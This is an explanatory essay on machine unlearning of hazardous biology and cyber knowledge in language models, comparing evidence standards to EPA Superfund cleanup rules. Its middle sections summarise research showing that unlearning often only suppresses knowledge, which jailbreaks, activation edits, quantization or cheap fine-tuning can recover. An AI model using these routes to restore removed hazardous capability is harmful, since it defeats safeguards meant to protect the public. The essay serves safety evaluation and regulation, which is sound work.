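# What Standard of Evidence Should Show That Unlearning Removed Hazardous Knowledge

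## What an unlearning claim says and how contaminated sites are declared clean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces the idea to the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. Researchers have since applied the technique to hazardous knowledge, meaning information or skill in a model that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer that has used it may tell a regulator that the dangerous capability is gone, and the regulator must then decide what evidence would make that claim believable. Environmental agencies have faced a similar decision for decades, whenever someone treats polluted soil and asks for the land to be declared clean, and they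 have documented in detail how they make it.

### Why knowledge is hard to take out of a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token) well. Even the research models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which were small by commercial standards, had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training does not store each fact in one place. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can therefore find and delete a single item in the parameters like an entry in a database. Some of a model's abilities, such as a general grasp of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, come from patterns across many texts rather than from any one document.

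This first long stage is pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. It seems to leave most of the model's underlying capabilities unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over these capabilities, and that more fine-tuning can quickly revive the ones it hid.

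Removal is of interest, even though training a model to refuse is easier, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still contain the answer. While a company keeps the model on its own servers, it can filter requests and watch for abuse. It loses these protections with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the filters and fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

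Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, group approaches to hazardous capabilities by when they act. A developer can restrict access to a capability the model has, try to remove the capability after pretraining, or keep it from forming. Unlearning is an attempt at removal. The usual way to keep a capability from forming is pretraining filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data. Developers make much the same claim for filtering as for unlearning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights.

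Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that removing knowledge of chemistry, biology or computer security can damage legitimate uses, because the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. They also argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it kept.

### The definition that came from privacy

The privacy work left the field an exact definition of success. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part of D whose influence should go. The rest, R = D \ F, is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on R alone. Training involves chance, so the definition compares distributions of possible models:

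Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained one, L is the distribution of models that each procedure yields, Dist is the chosen distance measure and τ is the tolerance. The retrained model is one kind of reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the data in question. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this definition and call everything else by another name, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

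Hazardous knowledge fits the definition badly. Nobody can write out F in full because, as Liu observes, a piece of knowledge appears in countless forms across news articles, books and casual messages. A model could also satisfy the definition and still be dangerous if the retain set holds enough related material for a retrained model to infer the hazardous knowledge. In a harmless example from Bogen and colleagues, an image generator could still draw Mickey Mouse after its developers had kept copyrighted pictures of him out of the training data, because personal photographs showing the character had stayed in.

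A regulator worried about weapons cares whether a model has the capability, whichever document it came from. Yoon and colleagues accept removing the capability as a legitimate goal and object only to calling it "unlearning". The safety literature still uses the term, so the useful part of their work is the practical advice to check what guarantee a developer is giving and which model it uses as the benchmark for success.

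### Three claims under one word

A developer's claim to have removed hazardous knowledge means, at its weakest, non-disclosure, which is when the model does not output the knowledge if asked in an ordinary way. Evaluators usually check this with WMDP, a fixed set of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Proxy knowledge is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. The evaluator tests the base model (the model before unlearning), applies the method and tests again. The biology questions offer four answers each, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent. A drop to that score shows that the model's behavior has changed but not why, because a model that has lost the knowledge can get the same score as one whose processing of the topic is merely scrambled.

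A stronger claim is that the model resists elicitation, meaning that nobody can get the knowledge out of it as it stands, however they ask. Only people who try to break the model can produce evidence for this. Yoon and colleagues review studies in which paraphrases, questions in other languages and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) often brought back content that the model had supposedly forgotten. People with the weights can go further and manipulate the model's internal activations as it runs. Failed attempts support the claim only to the extent that they were skillful.

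Another claim is tamper resistance, which means that nobody can cheaply teach the model the knowledge again. *DETER* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of recovering a suppressed capability by fine-tuning the model on material from the forbidden field. No model can be completely tamper-resistant, because a model that can learn biology can learn it again. The claim therefore has to specify a recovery cost, which is the data, computing and money needed to bring the model back to the performance it would have had without removal. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien's models would now cost less than $100 for someone who already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

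None of these claims can substitute for another. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites the finding that current unlearning methods and ordinary safety fine-tuning both mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it, so a model can pass WMDP and then fail soon after someone starts to retrain it. Less obviously, a model can lack hazardous knowledge and resist learning it, yet still help someone who supplies it. O'Brien's filtered models withstood far more adversarial fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining, but they could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

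Yoon and colleagues accept that it is enough for a model not to answer when the aim is to control its outputs, but not when the removal has to survive later changes to the model. In many products the danger is exposure, so the owner only needs users to be unable to draw the content out. In practice, the standard depends on who holds the weights. If a company serves a model through its own interface and offers no fine-tuning, non-disclosure and resistance to elicitation cover most of what a customer could attempt. For an open-weight model, tamper resistance is the claim that matters, and a low WMDP score is hardly evidence of it.

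### The Superfund sequence

Superfund is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) program for cleaning up land polluted with hazardous substances. EPA's *About the Superfund Cleanup Process* describes the stages. A resident, a state agency or an EPA regional office reports a possible release. EPA reviews the site's history, tests air, water and soil, and scores the risk. A score of 28.50 or more makes the site eligible for the National Priorities List of the most serious sites. An investigation then determines what the contamination is and how far it has spread, while a feasibility study compares treatments by performance and cost. EPA publishes a proposed plan, takes public comments and records its chosen remedy in the Record of Decision. Engineers then design the remedy and crews carry it out.

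When the building work ends, the site reaches "construction completion". EPA grants this status even if contamination is still above the final cleanup level. A finished groundwater treatment plant, for example, may need to pump for years before the water is clean. A separate document, which EPA's *Superfund Glossary* calls a "close out report", contains the project manager's verification that the site has met its cleanup standards. EPA takes a site off the list only after the site has met all its cleanup goals and the public has had another chance to comment. Where hazardous substances remain above levels that would allow unrestricted use, the law or EPA policy generally requires a review every five years, and legal terms called reopeners can let a regulator demand more work later.

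A developer that has run an unlearning method on its model has reached the equivalent of construction completion. It has done the work but does not yet have evidence that the work succeeded.

### A standard is more than a number

EPA's guidance on such evidence for soil is *Methods for Evaluating the Attainment of Cleanup Standards*, a statistical manual from the years after Congress revised the Superfund law in 1986. It treats a cleanup standard as having three parts: the level, a concentration that the agency judges protective of health and the environment; the sampling plan, which sets how many samples to take, from what area, and in what pattern; and the decision rule, which fixes how to compare the results with the level. The manual calls an order to clean a site until a chemical is below 50 milligrams per kilogram "incomplete" because it leaves open whether the limit applies to the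 average or to every patch of ground, and how many measurements are needed to show that the site meets it.

The sampling plan matters so much because almost all of the soil goes unmeasured. In EPA's example, the bottom of a four-hectare lagoon has about 10 million places to take a core, and the crew measures 100 of them. Any claim about the whole lagoon is an inference from those 100 cores.

EPA shows how weak sampling requirements can undermine a strict cleanup limit. Suppose a regulator sets a strict limit but takes only five samples after the cleanup and requires only 80 percent confidence that the site's average is below the limit. A site whose true average is exactly at the limit then has a one-in-five chance of passing. With so few samples, that chance falls slowly as the true average rises, so a site well above the limit may also pass. Declaring a contaminated site clean in this way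 is called false clearance. A regulator can weaken the standard by taking fewer samples without changing the published limit, whereas everyone can see the change if it raises an arsenic limit from 20 to 25 micrograms per kilogram.

By comparison, a statement that a model's WMDP score has fallen to near chance gives a level and little else. A full standard would also specify which questions evaluators ask and in what languages, how long skilled people spend attacking the model, which fine-tuning runs they try, and whether one successful extraction fails the model or only a poor average does. For tamper resistance, the level would be the resources needed to recover the knowledge. The sensible decision rule would probably be based on the successful attack that needed the fewest resources, rather than on the average, since an attacker has no reason to use more than necessary.

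### Where the comparison may fail

We can test whether each part of cleanup practice is a good guide for AI models, and some differences are already clear.

Random sampling works for arsenic in soil because the unsampled spots are, on the whole, similar to the sampled ones. But someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the cases where unlearning failed. A single prompt or fine-tuning run that recovers the hazardous knowledge is enough, so an average over thousands of ordinary questions may not measure the risk of deliberate misuse.

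A contaminated site also stays in one place and cannot be copied, so EPA can restrict its use and check it again in five years. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot restrict or fix the copies people have already downloaded if a problem is discovered later, so the decision to clear an open-weight model is close to final. Copying does make testing easier. EPA warns that taking samples from a finished cap over contaminated ground might damage the cap, whereas evaluators can damage one copy of a model and start again with an identical one.

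The most important difference may be that toxicologists can calculate the effects of exposure to a chemical. In EPA's hypothetical example, arsenic above 20 micrograms per kilogram at a particular smelter gives workers a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of oral cancer. Such figures are rougher than they look, and EPA concedes that the standard crews apply in the field does not reflect the uncertainty in the risk estimate. But toxicologists can still trace the steps from concentration to contact to illness. Nobody has an equally settled way to turn ten points on WMDP into a probability of an attack. Bogen and colleagues identify part of the problem by distinguishing a model's outputs from how people use them. An innocuous answer can serve a harmful plan, and a test of the model alone cannot measure that.

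## What unlearning methods change inside a model

A crew that finds contaminated soil can cover it, treat it or dig it out and take it away. A cover of clay or asphalt leaves the contaminant in place and protects people only as long as it holds. Treatment changes the contaminant itself, for instance by using microbes to break down a solvent, but usually leaves some residue. An inspector has to know which method the crew used before deciding where to sample, because clean topsoil above a cover is no evidence about the ground underneath.

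Early claims about unlearning described it as removing hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, for example, wrote in its announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that teach a model to refuse. Later work on unlearned models' internals mostly suggests something closer to suppression, with the knowledge still in the model but harder to access, though the methods differ and so does the quality of the evidence about them.

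### Making hazardous text improbable

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the base model on two losses at once, a loss being a number that training tries to make small. The forget loss rewards the model for losing its grip on the forget set, and the retain loss rewards it for keeping everything else:

minimize ℓ_f(θ; F) + λ ℓ_r(θ; R)

θ stands for the parameters and λ sets the balance. In practice, R is a sample of ordinary text, not the whole remaining training set. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve published methods by their forget loss. Some drive the model's output probabilities away from the base model's, some disrupt its internal representations, and some train it to reply "I don't know", which is hard to tell apart from ordinary refusal training.

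Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest way to change the probabilities. Training normally raises π_θ(y|x), the probability that the model assigns to text y after prompt x. Gradient ascent takes the same kind of small steps in the opposite direction, so it minimizes

L_GA(θ) = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E_F is the average over the forget set. The hope is that walking back up the slope undoes the descent that put the knowledge there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why this goes wrong. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, and the push on an example does not weaken after the model has stopped producing it. The parameters keep moving, other abilities fail as well, and the model ends up writing gibberish. Zhang and Lin's team call this catastrophic collapse. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds that gradient ascent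 does not retrace the original path of training at all. The survey's authors conclude that it starts a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and Lin's repair. It borrows from preference training, in which people mark one answer as better and another as worse, and it keeps only the worse answers, with the forget set in their place. The loss is

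L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) E_F[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_base(y|x))^β)]

where π_base is the probability under the base model and β is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its derivative shows what the change achieves: each example gets the gradient ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β at 1, the multiplier is down to about 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its old value, and it goes on shrinking. As β approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

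With the brake, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half or more of the data in TOFU, a test that uses biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of it. But the loss depends only on the probability of particular texts, so any change to the parameters that makes those texts unlikely will lower it, including one that leaves the facts in the model and blocks the usual way of retrieving them.

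### Scrambling the signal

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as text passes through its layers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the test. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction u once and keeps it for the whole run, and then fine-tunes on two terms:

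L_forget = E_F ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = E_R ‖h_θ(x) − h_base(x)‖²

The total loss is L_forget + α L_retain, where h_θ(x) is the activation at the chosen layer for text x, h_base(x) is the unmodified base model's activation on the same text, c is a large number and α is a weight. The forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward one large, meaningless vector. The retain term keeps the activations on other text close to the base model's. Li and Pan's team found that updating the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, so most of the network keeps its old parameters.

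RMU's forget set for biology came from research papers, and its retain set was Wikipedia text. The researchers had also collected harmless biology text to retain, but RMU worked better without it, because text so close to the forget set tended to reteach the unlearned material. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 percent to 31.2 percent, where chance is 25 percent. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. RMU also unintentionally removed knowledge of introductory virology.

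The case that RMU deletes knowledge rested partly on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, whatever the model outputs. Li and colleagues trained probes on every layer of the unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the models represent the answer plainly in their activations but don't output it. It is weaker evidence of deletion, because RMU heavily distorts the activations, so probes would also do badly if the knowledge remained unused in the parameters.

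### Starting clean, cutting out, and never putting in

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. For each text x the student adjusts its parameters to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, usually by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

L_distill = E_x[KL(π_teacher(·|x) ‖ π_student(·|x))]

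When an unlearned model is distilled into a student that starts from random parameters, the student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. Knowledge that the teacher holds but never expresses could therefore be absent from the student. This requires something close to a second training run, and any hazardous knowledge that the teacher still reveals can pass to the student. Fan, Wang and colleagues list among the defenses a variant that needs less computing, in which the student is a copy of a trained model with noise added to its parameters. Adding less noise should save more computing but preserve more of the old model.

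Another idea is to confine updates from hazardous text to a reserved block of parameters during training, then delete that block at the end. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) say they plan to test this because searching for the right parameters after training worked poorly.

They ran four such searches on small models and harmless facts. In one, they located the parts of a model that seemed to hold facts about film directors and deleted them. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before neighboring film facts began to suffer. RMU, which involves no search, lowered accuracy by about 0.70, although they did not check the damage from removing that much. In another, knowledge removed by editing the features for a topic was hard to recover, but the same was true for several edits to randomly chosen features, so the resistance may have come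 from the type of edit rather than its location. They also reset a small model's entries for 140 names, which cut its recall of related facts to 0.06. Transplanting entries from a separately trained twin brought recall back to 0.77. This recovery does not establish that most of the knowledge had survived deeper in the network, because transplanted entries carry facts themselves. They raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a comparison model that had never seen the facts.

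Pretraining filtering avoids the search. A developer uses a classifier or keyword list to flag documents in the training data D, removes the flagged set F*, and trains on D \ F*. If F* is exactly the forget set, the result is the retrained reference model of the privacy definition, with no hidden hazardous knowledge to recover. The equality fails if the filter misses any hazardous document, and the model loses useful knowledge when the filter drops harmless ones. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. O'Brien's filtered models may have been so hard to retrain because filtering left little hazardous knowledge to recover.

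### Whether the knowledge is gone or out of reach

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes among suppressing behavior, weakening internal representations, and true forgetting, its term for meeting the privacy definition. None of the method families it surveys achieves true forgetting. But the standard is strict, and a model could fail it even if most of the hazardous knowledge were gone. Experiments that examine a model's internals and try to undo the suppression give better evidence of how much knowledge remains.

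The clearest evidence on RMU comes from an informal 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. It compared the activations of Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on hazardous prompts. The activations matched until layer 8, where those of the RMU version suddenly grew much larger. The average difference gave the direction of the added "junk", one for biology and one for cybersecurity. When the researchers stopped the model from writing along these directions, without any retraining, it became coherent again and recovered about 71 percent of its lost WMDP score in biology and 45 percent in cybersecurity. For biology, most of the apparent removal in this model was therefore noise added on top of knowledge that still worked. The researchers suspect that the rest came from neurons that RMU had repurposed to produce noise, but their early checks were inconclusive.

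Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced RMU's random vector with one that corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as truthfulness. On Zephyr-7B, the random vector lowered the WMDP score from 54.4 to 25.6 and the truthfulness vector lowered it to 28.2, but the truthfulness vector also raised the score on a multiple-choice test of truthful answers from 39.0 to 44.9 percent. The method adds something to the model, since the same step can lower hazardous scores and install an unrelated habit. Two models with nearly the same low score can therefore behave quite differently.

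RMU is an easy case because it works by adding one large vector. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* applies a similar test to more methods. For NPO, removing a single direction recovered 64 percent of the lost score. General knowledge did not change and removing random directions had no effect, so the recovery is unlikely to be an accident of the editing. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, showed no confirmed recovery. It may have deleted more of the knowledge, or it may have blocked the knowledge across many directions, which this test would miss.

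Proud and Fram tested whether facts remained after unlearning by changing only the question. They used RMU on geography facts in Qwen3 models and strengthened the edit until the models ranked possible completions poorly, scoring between 0.47 and 0.60. They then asked the models about each candidate answer as a yes-or-no question and ranked the candidates by the probability of "Yes". The true answer came first for every fact in all eight runs. The facts remained recognizable even though the edits had damaged other abilities beyond the researchers' limits.

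The layers where unlearning blocks knowledge seem to vary. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. The representations barely differed through the first two-thirds of the layers, with Chinese a partial exception, and diverged sharply near the output. The paper infers that unlearning mainly changed how the model turned its representations into words. In Zephyr, RMU starts interfering at much earlier layers. This evidence is all indirect, because nobody can yet read knowledge from the parameters of a large model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks where this is possible, and finds that knowledge can persist after unlearning there too.

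### Why small changes undo it

A common explanation uses a landscape. Imagine each setting of the parameters as a point on a map and the loss as the height of the ground. Training stops in a low place, which may be a broad basin or a narrow crack. In a crack, a small step in almost any direction leads steeply up. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat fine-tuning by an attacker as such a step, δ, and ask for a model that stays low on the forget loss wherever a step of up to length ρ might land:

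minimize over θ, maximize over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ: ℓ_f(θ + δ; F) + λ ℓ_r(θ; R)

To a first approximation, this method adds a penalty, ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖, on the steepness of the forget loss, which steers training toward parameters where that loss is flat. The original NPO model had regained the unlearned knowledge after one pass over a few dozen forget examples. Flattening the loss made models harder to retrain on that knowledge and somewhat harder to jailbreak.

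Nobody even has to attack the model. Companies often shrink a model by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a few allowed values. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured the effect on models that had unlearned a set of BBC News articles. On average the models kept about 13 percent of the original knowledge at full precision and about 54 percent after rounding to four bits. If rounding shifts the parameters by Δ, the loss changes by roughly

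gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the slope and H the curvature. Wang and Deng's team found the forget loss much more sharply curved than the retain loss, which would explain why the forgetting broke and the rest of the model did not. Their results also hold a warning about one way to pass such a test. Gradient ascent with no retain loss scored zero on the forgotten articles before and after rounding, and zero on the articles it should have kept.

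Much of the rounding result may have a simpler explanation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that unlearning usually changes each parameter by less than the gap between neighboring four-bit values. Rounding then gives the edited parameter the same value as the original, which erases most of the edit. Eight-bit rounding does less harm because its steps are finer. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies, since a flatter basin doesn't help if rounding erases the edit.

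Proud and Fram found a milder form of the same effect when they saved a model in 16-bit numbers after training it in 32-bit ones, which is a routine step. In some early runs, the drop in likelihood on the target material was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the model they had measured during training. Rounding could also undo much of an attacker's relearning, but only when the relearning was weak. The gentlest run they tried lost 82 percent of its gains, while stronger runs kept nearly all of theirs. An evaluator who tests a different numerical version from the one people will download can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the unlearning worked.

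Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at activations instead of the landscape. They took a model's activations on the forget set and found the directions along which these vary most, known as principal components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change, while changes to the minor components lasted better. In their simplified theory, the share that an attacker recovers along component k after T steps is about

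1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. The dominant directions are the ones that many texts have in common, so almost any related text pushes the model back along them.

Xiao and colleagues then built a method that strips the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. It hardly helped when added to plain RMU. Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6 percent on the WMDP cybersecurity questions before unlearning, and relearning brought the RMU version back to 54.6 percent without the stripping step and 53.9 percent with it. The method worked better when combined with two other techniques, one of which filters dominant directions out of the training updates. That model scored 25.9 percent after unlearning and 31.6 percent after relearning,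 with general knowledge almost unchanged. After relearning, the same combination scored 37.2 percent without the stripping step and 37.6 percent when random directions were stripped instead, so the choice of directions does seem to matter. Xiao and colleagues also tried the flattening approach and found its benefits inconsistent. Their results cover relearning, and they leave jailbreaks and quantization to future work. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model but hard to recover with this kind of retraining.

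### Sorting the methods by what stays in place

Training a model to say "I don't know" hides hazardous knowledge but leaves it in the model. RMU mostly hides biology knowledge, though it also removes some, and NPO does much the same, judging by the one-direction test. Working on minor components is an attempt to remove the knowledge more thoroughly. Gradient ascent without a retain loss may well destroy the knowledge, but it also ruins the model's other abilities. Deleting a reserved block of parameters would remove the knowledge, provided that training had kept it inside the block. Distillation transfers the wanted abilities to a new model and abandons the old one. Filtering the training data leaves nothing to remove, because the model never learns the hazardous knowledge.

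Agencies do accept caps, on the condition that somebody maintains the barrier and stops people from digging. A company can similarly maintain a block on a model it serves itself, but not in downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The evidence above suggests that some of these blocks are easy to remove.

The sorting misleads if it suggests that hazardous knowledge is stored separately in the network, because the same parameters serve harmless skills and deeper removal damages those skills. Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from an eight-billion-parameter model while keeping Bash. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 0.455 to 0.114 within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at a chosen level. In five further runs they trained the model to keep Bash as they removed Perl, and all five damaged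 Bash before reaching the target. Editing a single layer was gentler and stopped cleanly every time, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost Perl ability.

An inspector cannot see a block in a model, because it consists of changes to the same kind of numbers that store the knowledge. The same method can produce a shallow block or a deep one, depending on the layers and settings the developer chose. A regulator therefore learns little from hearing that a developer used RMU. It would be more useful to have a record of what happened when someone tried to remove the block from the model in question, in the numerical format that users will run.

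After unlearning removes a fact from a model's parameters, the model may still be able to get it from another source. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that current systems often connect a model to document stores, saved memories and other tools, each of which can hold the target information or bring it back after the model has changed. For such a system, a removal claim that covers only the parameters is incomplete.

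## How much remaining capability is acceptable

Unlearning methods that keep a model useful tend to leave some hazardous knowledge behind, and a model that has lost all such knowledge can still relearn it. A regulator who allowed no hazardous capability would have to reject every capable model. Environmental agencies rarely require the removal of all contamination from land. They set an acceptable level, publish the calculation behind it, and adjust it to how people will use the land.

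### Why cleanup law accepts a residue

The National Contingency Plan, the federal regulation for Superfund cleanups, requires a remedy to protect human health and the environment and to meet the relevant limits in other environmental laws unless EPA waives them (eCFR, current text). EPA weighs cost and practicality only when choosing among remedies that meet both requirements. A protective remedy may leave some contamination in place. For known or suspected carcinogens, an acceptable level is generally one that adds between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime chance of cancer, on an upper-bound estimate. Where other laws supply no adequate limit, EPA starts from 1 in 1,000,000 but may accept a higher risk, for instance because laboratories can't measure the substance at such low levels.

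The plan does not require cleanup to zero, even where zero is the official goal. The Safe Drinking Water Act sets both a health goal and an enforceable limit for a contaminant. A Superfund cleanup of drinking water has to meet the health goal where it is relevant, unless that goal is zero, in which case the cleanup has to meet the enforceable limit.

One reason to accept some remaining capability is that removal also does harm. The EPA can waive a cleanup limit if meeting it would put people at more risk than another remedy would, or if meeting it is technically impracticable. Owners of closed nuclear sites have to count expected deaths from transport accidents when they decide how much more contaminated material to haul away. Unlearning can remove useful knowledge along with the hazardous kind. RMU also took out introductory virology, and a stricter target would probably have taken out more.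 A regulator setting a level for models has to weigh the harm to people such as vaccine researchers and network defenders against the reduction in risk.

Other agencies have accepted far more residual risk than Superfund does. A National Academies table of 1987 figures lists the cancer risk remaining at US workplace limits as 8 in 1,000 for arsenic and 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene. The arsenic figure is 80 times the upper end of the Superfund range.

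### From a cancer risk to a soil level

People who live on contaminated land swallow small amounts of soil from their hands and from dust. Their average daily dose over a lifetime, in milligrams of the chemical per kilogram of body weight, is

dose = (C × I × F × T) / (W × A × 10⁶)

C is the concentration in the soil in milligrams per kilogram, I is the soil swallowed per day in milligrams, F is the days of exposure per year, T is the years of exposure, W is body weight in kilograms, and A is the averaging time, which for cancer is the number of days in a lifetime. The 10⁶ converts milligrams of soil to kilograms. Multiplying the dose by a slope factor S, the added lifetime cancer risk per unit of daily dose, gives the risk R. Rearranging gives the highest concentration that keeps the risk at R:

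C = (R × W × A × 10⁶) / (S × I × F × T)

*Risk Calculations*, guidance from the state-led Interstate Technology & Regulatory Council (ITRC), adds a factor for how readily the body absorbs the chemical from soil. The example here uses 1 for that factor.

EPA's current defaults for an adult resident are 80 kilograms of body weight, 100 milligrams of soil a day, 350 days a year and 26 years. The 26 years is a 90th percentile, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Update of Standard Default Exposure Factors* (2014), so about nine in ten residents stay no longer than that. EPA's *Recommended Default Exposure Factors* (2014) uses a lifetime of 70 years, or 25,550 days. For an invented chemical with a slope factor of 1 per mg/kg-day and a target risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the level is

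C = (0.000001 × 80 × 25,550 × 1,000,000) / (1 × 100 × 350 × 26) = 2,044,000 / 910,000 ≈ 2.2 mg/kg

At a target risk of 1 in 10,000 it is 100 times higher, about 225 mg/kg. Future use enters through F and T, as the same sum shows for a visitor who comes 35 days a year:

| Target lifetime cancer risk | Resident, 350 days a year | Visitor, 35 days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2 mg/kg | 22 mg/kg |
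| 1 in 100,000 | 22 mg/kg | 225 mg/kg |
| 1 in 10,000 | 225 mg/kg | 2,250 mg/kg |

The permitted concentration varies a thousandfold across the table with the target risk and the use of the land, even though the chemical's toxicity is the same throughout. EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)*, which risk assessors use for a first look at a site, all assume a target risk of 1 in 1,000,000. A real calculation for a home would also account for children, who weigh less, and for other ways the chemical can enter the body.

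Agencies can set different limits based on the same science. The National Academies' *Remedial Objectives, Remedy Selection, and Site Closure* reports that Massachusetts set its drinking water limit for perchlorate at 2 parts per billion and California set its limit at 6, although both relied on the same toxicological study. Massachusetts had calculated a health-based value of 0.49 but chose 2 to make compliance easier. For soil, ITRC's *Use of Risk Assessment in Management of Contaminated Sites* (2008) found that states' numbers differ little, but that how officials apply them in the field can change the outcome by orders of magnitude.

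Still, an objector can see which assumption produced a soil level and contest it. If a developer reports a low benchmark score without explaining why it is low enough, an objector has no stated assumption to contest.

### Technology, background and risk

The EPA classifies its standards by how the limit is set. In a technology-based standard, the limit depends on what good equipment can do. Wastewater treatment plants, for example, must meet a performance level that engineers have worked out for each industry, with an allowance for normal variation so that a properly run plant will rarely exceed the limit.

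For AI, the standard would be the best available method. A regulator would run the leading unlearning method several times, because results vary between runs, and require other developers to do about as well on the same tests without a greater loss of general ability. For instance, one model unlearned with Xiao and colleagues' combined method scored 31.6 percent on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning, far below its score with plain RMU. A limit a little above 32 percent for that model and attack would have been demanding but achievable.

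The advantage of such a limit is that someone has already met it. But the best method may still leave a model dangerous, and that model would then pass. The regulator would also need to state the limit as a number. Cleanup rules often call for removing contamination "to the maximum extent practicable", but the National Academies found no federal or state rule that defines this explicitly, for instance as a 70 percent reduction. Without a definition, officials struggle to decide when a site is finished. A developer's promise to remove as much hazardous knowledge as possible would have the same problem.

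A background-based standard takes its limit from the level found in the surroundings. The operator of a hazardous waste facility compares groundwater at the site with groundwater that has not yet reached it, so the operator isn't held responsible for contamination that flows in from a neighbor. The background level is estimated from a statistical sample, so EPA can calculate how often the comparison will wrongly pass or fail a facility.

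A model has two plausible backgrounds. One is a reference model trained without the hazardous data, and the standard would be parity with it, though even a reference model may work out dangerous things from what it did learn. The other is what people can already get from public sources such as search engines, textbooks and journals. AI policy researchers call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

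Under this threshold, a developer may release a model if the difference between what an attacker can do with it and without it is close enough to zero. This is sensible, since withholding a fact that anyone can find in a library protects nobody. But it is hard to decide what the baseline should include. If it includes other AI models, one careless release raises it for everyone, and later developers can truthfully report that their models add almost nothing. If it excludes them, a regulator may block a model even though an equally capable one is free to download, which inconveniences legitimate users and barely slows an attacker.

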